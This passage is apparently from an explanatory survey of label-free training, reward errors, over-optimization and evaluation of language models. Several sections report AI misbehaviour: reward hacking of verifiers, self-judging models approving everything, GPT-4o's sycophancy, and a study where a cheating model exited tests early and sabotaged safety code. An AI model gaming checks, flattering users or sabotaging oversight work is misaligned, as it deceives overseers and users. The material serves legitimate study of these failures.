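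Training before reinforcement learning affected the results. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces, after which majority-vote training improved it. Majority-vote training did not improve the model when the same problems came with only the final written solutions. Training on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains, but only in combination with the traces. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers, since a model that reaches right answers by unrelated reasoning has little to generalize from.

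In a separate experiment with known answers, Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the mistake a majority vote makes. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well as with all the true answers. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse starting at 50%.

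### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this tolerance by looking at the whole batch. A trainer adds up the gradients from many prompts to update one set of shared parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong vote on 17 × 6 therefore has little effect on how the model answers that question. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether they push the parameters in the same direction across many prompts.

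They compare the majority-vote update with the update that the true answers would give on the same samples:

G(vote) = (1 − s) × G(true) + E

E is the part of the vote's update at right angles to the true one. The shrinkage s is the share of the true update that the vote fails to deliver, and it works like a lower learning rate. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G(true). Only misdirection changes where the model goes, and the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

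cos = (1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + R²)

Misdirection depends on how vectors add up. The sum of B unrelated vectors of equal length grows like √B, as in a random walk, while the sum of vectors that share a direction grows like B. Let ρ be the average alignment between the gradients of two different prompts, which is close to their average cosine. If half the votes are wrong, the errors are as long as the true gradients and the true gradients have a ρ of 0.02, the formula in the paper gives these values of R:

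| Prompts in the batch | Errors with ρ = 0 | Errors with ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors average out as the batch grows, even when half the votes are wrong, but errors that share a direction never fully average out, however large the batch.

For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the true gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 on prompts where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The corresponding averages for the errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for gradients from random rewards. The true gradients began to outweigh prompt-specific noise at roughly 40 to 50 prompts, well below the 256 in a training batch.

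Two updates from different prompts never match exactly, even when both use true answers. For this model, true-answer updates from two halves of a batch had a cosine of 0.606, and a vote update from one half and a true-answer update from the other had a cosine of 0.600. After correcting for this sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the cosine between vote and true-answer updates is between 0.997 and 1.013 on five Qwen and Llama models. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and values above 1 are estimation error. These estimates describe the average direction over very many prompts. On single batches during training, the uncorrected cosine was between 0.81 and 0.97.

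The comparison excludes prompts where every sample has the same true reward, because they contribute nothing to the true update. Votes often do produce an update on these prompts. Including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 but left the corrected cosine near 1, at 0.985.

To separate the number of errors from their direction, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true rewards on a fixed set of samples. They either chose the rewards at random or flipped those of the longest correct and shortest wrong answers, which amounts to favoring short answers on every prompt. The corrected cosines with the true update were:

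| Share of rewards flipped | Random choice | Choice by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping the reward with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 30% the model still moves in the right direction, but at 40% of the speed. Self-certainty also applies the same preference, for confident wording, across all prompts, and its cosine was only 0.90.

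When the majority answer to a prompt is wrong, training on the other prompts in the batch can help correct it. In the first training batch, 76 prompts with a mix of right and wrong samples had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. On 134 hard test problems outside the training set, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. Making the model's initial majority answer to each problem more likely can't produce such corrections.

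Training on true answers still ended ahead. After 20 steps, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was:

| Training | Gain for a single sample | Majority of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.7% |
| Majority vote | +23.7 points | 77.2% |
| True answers | +26.2 points | 84.5% |

Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have given by voting. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap, so noise within each batch is probably not the cause. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from different steps were slightly aligned, which may contribute to the gap. The errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for random rewards, and their sum grew slightly faster than a random walk. The researchers trained only one model, for 26 steps, and did not establish what caused the gap.

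### How a small shared drift can grow

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how a shared drift could turn into a collapse. The paper models N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The logit for + on problem i is

z(i) = u(i) + λ × v

where u(i) affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem's logit is

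F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push is positive when + is the likelier answer and negative when − is.

Suppose half the problems start with a logit of +0.5 and half with −0.5, so that each favors one answer with a probability of 0.62. The pushes are +0.058 and −0.058, and they cancel in v. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. They no longer cancel, so v moves further in the direction of the shift and the imbalance grows. This continues while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 for the problems. Once p is outside that range, a common shift shrinks.

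The outcome depends on which happens first. Each problem settles on its own answer at a speed proportional to 1/N, because it gets only that share of the training, while v learns from every problem and grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. More problems therefore leave more time for the drift to take over. The critical number is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial chance shift and G measures how undecided the problems are at the start. In simulations with a λ of 0.1 and the logits above, the threshold was about 540 problems. Beyond it, every problem ended up with the same answer, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

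Ding also trained small transformers to compare two sums of three digits. A version designed without the shared direction never collapsed, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted individual outcomes poorly. Its predictions from the network's initial state were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. A bonus for balancing the two answers stopped the model from giving the same answer to every input. Accuracy still fell to chance because the answers then followed another pattern unrelated to the task. The paper did not test pretrained language models.

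The cancellation that Wilson and colleagues measured and the collapse in Ding's model probably describe different stages of training rather than conflict. In Ding's model, the pushes mostly cancel at first, and the collapse grows from the small remainder. The cosine of 0.03 between errors at different steps may be such a remainder, too small to matter over 20 steps but large enough to matter over 1,000. The theory would also explain why He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer. Neither study followed a language model's errors until a collapse, so this connection is untested.

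Fresh, varied prompts help errors cancel within each step, but in Ding's model a larger set of prompts also gives a shared drift more time to grow. If both hold for language models, the safest way to use majority vote as a reward is in a short training run that ends before the drift dominates.

### Checking instead of voting

A model can also judge whether each of its own answers is correct. This should help where checking is easier than solving, because the judgment can then add information that was not in the answer. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding an expression that works may take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The trainer has no solution, but the prompt states the target.

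Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters wrote expressions and then judged whether each one was correct in answer to a second prompt. Both learned much more from these judgments than from the average log-probability reward. The accuracy of the judgments fell around step 200, as the models found wrong answers that they judged correct, then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The smaller base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. An ordinary program could have checked the answers to this puzzle exactly, so the experiment is mainly a test of using a model's own judgments as the reward.

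Self-checking failed on a less clear-cut task. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a model checked whether its replies met a list of requirements taken from the prompt. The model's accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Because the same parameters wrote and judged the replies, the model could raise its reward by answering yes to every check. The proposed remedy trains the judge on examples with known verdicts and penalizes it for approving too often, which brings in some outside information. Training the policy doesn't change an external reward model, though the policy can still learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

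### Learning from the agreed solution

A majority-vote reward uses only the winning answer and discards the reasoning that led to it. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, use the reasoning as well. Their method, CANON, adds no outside information. It adapts the self-distillation described earlier, in which a copy of the model sees a reference solution, by replacing the reference with one of the model's own:

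1. The model writes 32 samples for a prompt and finds the majority answer.
2. From the samples with that answer, the trainer picks the one with the highest average log-probability.
3. A frozen copy of the model reads this solution along with the prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at every position of all 32 samples.
4. The model, which sees only the prompt, learns to match those probabilities.

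With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 83 unlabeled competition problems, single-sample accuracy on the same problems was:

| Training | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 0 |
| Majority-vote reward | 70.3% | 8.1 |
| CANON | 76.5% | 1.2 |
| The same method with verified solutions | 76.9% | 1.2 |

Teacher and student both ran without a thinking mode, so the gain can't come from the teacher's thinking, as it could in the earlier self-distillation experiments. The content of the solution also mattered. Showing the teacher only the majority answer gave 69.5%, and showing it a solution to a different problem gave 69.9%. On graduate-level science questions, verified solutions gave 62.5%, clearly better than the 54.6% from the model's own solutions.

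The gains depended on the state of the vote before training. Over 1,493 results from several models and tests, Gkountouras and colleagues found:

| Majority answer before training | Results | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, under half of the samples | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Correct, at least half of the samples | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, under half of the samples | 338 | +2.6 points |
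| Wrong, at least half of the samples | 41 | −3.0 points |

The method therefore helps most with problems the model can already solve by voting but often gets wrong in a single attempt. Confident mistakes got worse, but they were rare on these tests.

### A few known answers

Correcting a confident mistake requires information the model doesn't have. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, get it from a small set of problems with known answers, separate from the unlabeled problems the model will train on. They use the labeled set to train a second model, the corrector, which scores a solution to a given problem from 0 to 9. Its training gives extra weight to wrong answers that won the vote and correct answers that lost it. They then freeze the corrector.

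During training on the unlabeled problems, the corrector checks the most frequent answer and accepts it if the score is at least 5. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most frequent. If it accepts neither, every sample gets a reward of zero and the rewards produce no update.

Suppose 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. With a majority-vote reward, GRPO gives the 18 an advantage of +0.88 and all the others, including the correct ones, −1.13. If the corrector rejects the most common answer and accepts the second most common, the 10 correct samples get +1.48 and the rest get −0.67.

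The method beat majority vote in all nine combinations of model, corrector and problem set that Shen and colleagues tried. These are three of them, each with a 4-billion-parameter corrector:

| Model and unlabeled problems | Majority vote | TRUER | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 (mean of three runs) | 55.4% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 (one run) | 20.2% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
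| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH (one run) | 69.6% | 70.5% | 70.9% |

In the last of these, TRUER rewarded 73% fewer wrong answers than a majority vote on the same samples, but it also withheld rewards from more correct ones. Each update took about 24% longer.

The corrector in these runs was larger than the model it corrected, so it supplied outside information beyond the known answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter corrector, the gains over majority vote were only 1.0 point on AMC and 1.3 points on AIME. The known answers still mattered. Without its special training, the same small corrector brought the model to 19.0% on AIME, below majority vote.

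A corrector may be most useful on small problem sets like these. The AMC and AIME runs used ten problems per update and repeated each one 30 or 40 times. Wilson and colleagues found that shared gradients began to dominate at 40 to 50 prompts in the Qwen3 model they measured. With only ten, a wrong vote has few others to cancel it, and it recurs on every pass.

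## Errors in references and rewards, and how they are corrected

Reference answers can be wrong, and so can the programs, models and people that give rewards. Training on a wrong reference answer teaches the model to copy the error. An error in a reward has no effect until the model produces an output that receives too high a reward, and training then makes that output more common.

### Wrong reference answers

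A model trained perfectly to copy its references repeats their errors at the same rate. In the earlier example, where one reference in ten gave 17 × 6 as 112, the model gives 112 10% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.6 cuts that to about 2.5%. Lowering the temperature only helps while the wrong answer is in the minority. Many fine-tuning sets have a single reference per prompt, so there are no correct references to outnumber a wrong one, and similar mistakes across many prompts can become a general habit, as they did with majority votes.

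Developers can look for bad references by checking where the loss is high, though a high-loss token may be the most useful one in the text. Outside checks, such as the tests that Ettinger and colleagues ran on model-written code, are more reliable where they exist. Developers then correct or delete the bad examples and train again. This is tedious with millions of examples, but the errors are at least in a file where someone can find them.

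### True answers the model has no basis to know

A correct reference can also do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They called a fact unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

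The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after five to ten passes, the unknown facts had made almost no difference. By 50 passes, the model had memorized them and had become worse at answering questions it used to get right. In the run with only unknown facts, accuracy on facts the base model reliably knew fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% at the end.

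Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", using a set in which half the facts were unknown. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Reference for unknown facts | Length of training | Questions answered | Right when answering | Right over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
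| True answer | Stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

With early stopping, the relabeled model answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 57% for the other model, but it also answered fewer correctly. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, and many tests reward guessing.

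Gekhman and colleagues thought that the model was learning to give answers it had no grounds for. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for a different main cause. They taught a model invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random identifiers. The facts with realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. For example, after learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The facts with random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. A general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases, so the new facts were probably interfering with stored facts about entities with similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual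 Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

If interference is the cause, developers can still teach new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points, while this method lowered it by about 2 and taught the new facts nearly as well. Training only the attention layers also protected the known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

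Longer answers mix things the model knows with things it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split reference answers into single claims, quizzed the base model on each claim with five questions, and rewrote the answers without the claims it couldn't recall consistently. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the original or the rewritten answers and asked it about 500 entities of many kinds and 500 people:

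| Test | Training answers | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied entities | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Varied entities | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The rewritten answers made the model more reliable largely by making it more cautious. It refused to write half of the biographies and gave about half as many true claims about people. Removing only some of the unknown facts from the training answers may achieve little. In a further comparison, 51.8% of the biography claims were true when the training answers contained only known facts, 39.5% when half the facts were unknown, and 39.1% when all were unknown.

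### How training finds the errors in a reward

A reward model can overrate answers that nobody has ever looked at. Suppose a model writes a worthless answer once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. With a KL penalty of strength β, that answer's odds grow by a factor of e^(1/β), as the majority answer's did:

| β | Share of worthless answers after training |
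|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that the effect of the reward's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Some errors are harmless. If a reward model scores every answer exactly three points too high, the ranking stays the same, so choosing the best of many samples does no damage, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. Errors do harm when they favor something the model can produce more of.

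Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Human labels were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the judges. Its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

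- best-of-n sampling: R = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, that is a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 samples. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

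Random noise alone wouldn't make the true score fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, the true score rises half a point for every point gained on the proxy, and never drops. The fall must have another source, such as errors that are larger in the unusual text that optimization eventually produces.

More human judgments help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the true gain:

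gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. With p = 0.001, the limit stops rising at a divergence of about 6.4 for 300,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 3 million, so ten times the data raises the limit by only 17%. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is drawn independently from a bell curve, which surely isn't true of real answers, but the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

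### Programs that check the wrong thing

A verifier can check a constraint correctly and still be a poor reward. One prompt asked for an explanation that included exactly five numbers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier gave the reply full credit, but three judge models rated it 2.00 out of 10. They rated the same model's answer 9.33 when the request didn't include the constraint.

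*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* trained models against such checks. One attempted repair added a bonus for text that the original model found likely given the request alone, on the theory that a real answer is likelier than a string of digits. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a stronger model rating quality from 1 to 10, the results were:

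| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Verifier and strong KL penalty | 23.0% | 3.98 | – |
| Verifier and bounded likelihood | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

With the bonus, the model gave long, repetitive responses instead of short, evasive ones. The bonus was not the only cause of the fall in quality from 3.98 to 1.91, since training with the verifier alone had already lowered it to 2.16. A KL penalty strong enough to restore quality removed almost all of the gain in constraints met.

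The method in the last row gives the bonus only when a reply's likelihood falls within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's reply to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its reply to the request without constraints. Replies above the upper limit get no reward at all, so repetition is no longer rewarded. The method lost about two-thirds of the gain from using the verifier alone, though some of that gain had come from replies like the five digits.

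### User ratings as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

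OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had entered the reward, and people who reward flattery will also like a flattering model when they try it.

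OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behavior problems even if user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change the training, since restoring an old model does not fix the faulty reward.

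### When cheating spreads

Learning to exploit one reward can change how a model behaves in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make a program exit with a success code before the tests could fail.

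Once the model cheated regularly, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing code checks. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but not in many tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the spread to other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The experiment shows that cheating can spread to other misbehavior, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable environments.

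Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, expects the problem to become much more serious. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a high risk of AI taking over within three years (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The concern is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the scoring. The experiments above support the second part, but the timing is his own judgment.

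### Repairs and their limits

To notice over-optimization, a developer needs a score that training doesn't use. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap judge model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company, about 20 times as expensive, graded the same test answers. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the cheap judge climbed to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A constant difference in strictness could explain the gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

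They also tried dropping a random part of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. These are the stronger judge's scores:

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

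Dropping criteria reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better science model than any of these methods produced later. But a developer needs a trusted judge to find the peak, so Yang and colleagues offer dropout as a low-overhead addition.

Stopping at the right time matters because the damage is hard to undo, as Ye and Benton (2026) found in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* when training models to write short stories and plans for alignment research. In one version, they trained against a weak grader and regularly had an expert score about 100 samples. When the expert's scores dropped, they collected new expert feedback and improved the grader's instructions. In another version, they retrained the grader on fresh expert judgments at fixed intervals.

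For stories, training with an unimproved grader achieved 8% of the gain from training on the expert's own scores, and giving the grader better instructions raised this to as much as 35%. Retraining the grader achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, and all of it with three times fewer. Graders that learned from the expert's written reasoning were harder to exploit than graders that learned only from scores. The expert was a stronger language model, so results may differ with human experts, who are slower and disagree more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeatedly retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimization but helps less each time.

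A KL penalty needs no new judgments. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping. The model drifted less, but at any given divergence its true score was no better than without the penalty. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged divergence was only about 0.007, which would not have alarmed a developer watching the log. Training software often reports this figure per token, so the total for a long answer may have been much larger. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 points of accuracy on a larger test, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

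Switching to a grader that does better on a fixed test may not help in training. The same survey describes reward models that reason before scoring. They beat simpler ones on stored answers, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. Training leads the policy to produce answers that the grader gets wrong, rather than ordinary answers like those in a fixed test.

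### Is imitation safer?

Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should teach good behavior through imitation rather than reinforcement learning. With imitation, the model has no rater to exploit. If 1% of the training text shows bad behavior, a well-trained model should behave badly about 1% of the time on similar prompts, and nothing in the training pushes that share up. Filtering the text is also easier than rating outputs, because a filter has to work only on the text in the dataset, whereas a rater in online training has to handle anything the model learns to write.

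The usual reply is that imitation can't supply everything developers want. For example, nobody can collect demonstrations of an AI founding and running a new kind of company by itself, because it hasn't happened. Supporters of imitation can propose that the model make many attempts and then imitate the good ones, as selected by a program. As Davis and Recht's description implies, this is a simple form of reinforcement learning, so the program's errors in selecting attempts affect what the model learns.

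How much those errors matter depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 25% of its attempts and cheats successfully in 0.1%. If it learns to imitate every answer that passes the check, about 0.4% of its answers will be cheats, and more rounds won't change that, because the check treats both kinds of answer the same. If it solves the problem honestly in only 0.01% of attempts and still cheats in 0.1%, 91% of the answers that pass will be cheats. Pass-or-fail selection is therefore fairly safe for tasks the model can already do, but it is dangerous for the harder tasks that make reinforcement learning attractive. This is consistent with the instruction-following experiments, in which quality fell most on constraints about individual words, where the untrained models had been weakest.

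Preference training can lack the safety of imitation even without online sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in offline DPO and related methods. Their loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so training can always widen it further. Ordinary imitation has a natural stopping point, where the model's probabilities match the data. But the data may also contain flattery and deceit, and the 1% estimate is little evidence about prompts unlike any in the training text.

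### Correction during use

Once a model is in use and its parameters are fixed, it can correct a mistake only by writing more text. An error message, a failed test or a user's complaint signals that something is wrong. Without such feedback, the model has to detect the mistake itself, and early models were bad at this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% when it was asked to review its answers.

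Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on whose error it is. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Fourteen open models without reasoning training often fixed an error in the user's message but missed it in their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the ability to correct themselves but didn't use it. Tsui suggests that the training text is responsible, because people rarely publish a mistake followed by its correction. Reinforcement learning can teach models to correct themselves, because they are rewarded when they catch an error and reach the right answer.

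The 2026 experiments described earlier show partial progress. Qiu and Agarwal's model recovered from most mistakes in a partial answer without help, but did better with a reference solution. In the tests by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, a wrong draft lowered a model's accuracy even when the model was told to check it. Deleting a doubtful answer and starting again would be better than asking for a revision, especially with weaker models.

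Restarting doesn't help if the mistake is in information the model must carry forward. The model then needs a reliable outside record, like the true count in Serval's reminders.

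## Evaluation with and without reference answers

An evaluator may have the same kinds of information as a trainer: a full reference text, a final answer, a program that checks answers, or none of these. Random errors in a training signal can average out over thousands of updates. But an evaluation usually produces a single number that someone uses to choose between models, so a small bias can change which one they choose.

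### Perplexity and text overlap

When full reference texts are available, the measure that needs the least computation is held-out perplexity, the model's perplexity on texts that the developers kept out of training. Suppose a reference has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the perplexity is (1/0.1)^(1/3), or about 2.15. This means the model's average uncertainty per token was equal to that of a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. The calculation takes one pass over the text and detects improvements too small to change any of the model's answers.

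Models split text into tokens differently, which can make comparing their perplexities misleading. If another model gives the same text the same total probability but splits it into six tokens, its perplexity is only 1.47. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem. Perplexity also measures only predictions from true prefixes, which is why Arora and colleagues found it a poor guide to the errors in text that GPT-2 generates.

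For text that the model writes itself, older measures count overlap with the reference. BLEU, from machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, common for summaries, counts how much of the reference the output recovers. If the reference is "Seventeen times six is one hundred and two", two possible outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Words found in the reference | Neighboring pairs found |
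|---|---|---|
| Seventeen times six is one hundred and twelve | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| The product equals 102 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Scoring by word overlap with a reference can give a wrong answer a nearly perfect score and a correct answer zero. Perplexity has a related problem, because a model that would have worded the answer differently gives the reference a low probability. Having several references per question helps. Overlap works reasonably well where there are few ways to say something, as in transcribing speech, but for an explanation or a letter it mostly measures how closely the text resembles the reference.

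### Accuracy when the final answer is known

If the evaluator has only final answers, the wording no longer matters, but the way the system produces its answer does. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems a model gets right when it always takes the most likely token. Sampled accuracy, or pass@1, is its average success rate over random samples, and pass@N gives credit if any of N samples is right. Suppose three models face the same ten problems, each with a one-token answer:

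| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Greedy | Sampled | pass@10 | Majority of many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on six problems, 0 on four | 60% | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.9 on five problems, 0 on five | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0.3 on all ten, always behind a wrong answer at 0.4 | 0% | 30% | 97% | 0% |

Model A has the best greedy accuracy, B the best sampled accuracy and C the best pass@10. C's coverage makes it a good starting point for reinforcement learning and the best choice if a verifier will pick out the correct sample. Without a verifier, C is useless because a majority vote returns the wrong answer every time. Real models can also differ on one measure and not another. In the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, models trained with two different rewards had about the same greedy accuracy, but their accuracy at temperature 1 differed by eleven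 points.

Suppose a model writes ten samples for a problem and three are correct. Estimating pass@5 from the observed success rate gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, but this estimate is too low on average. An unbiased estimate counts the ways to choose five of the ten samples. Of the 252 ways, 21 contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 92%.

Lucky guesses also raise pass@N when answers are easy to guess. On questions with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@10 of 94%. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers are hard to guess. One question asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The natural answer is a formula, which an agent could write in many equivalent ways, so the researchers added values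 for the particle's mass and speed and asked for two numbers. They considered having a language model compare the formulas but decided that this would add a source of error.

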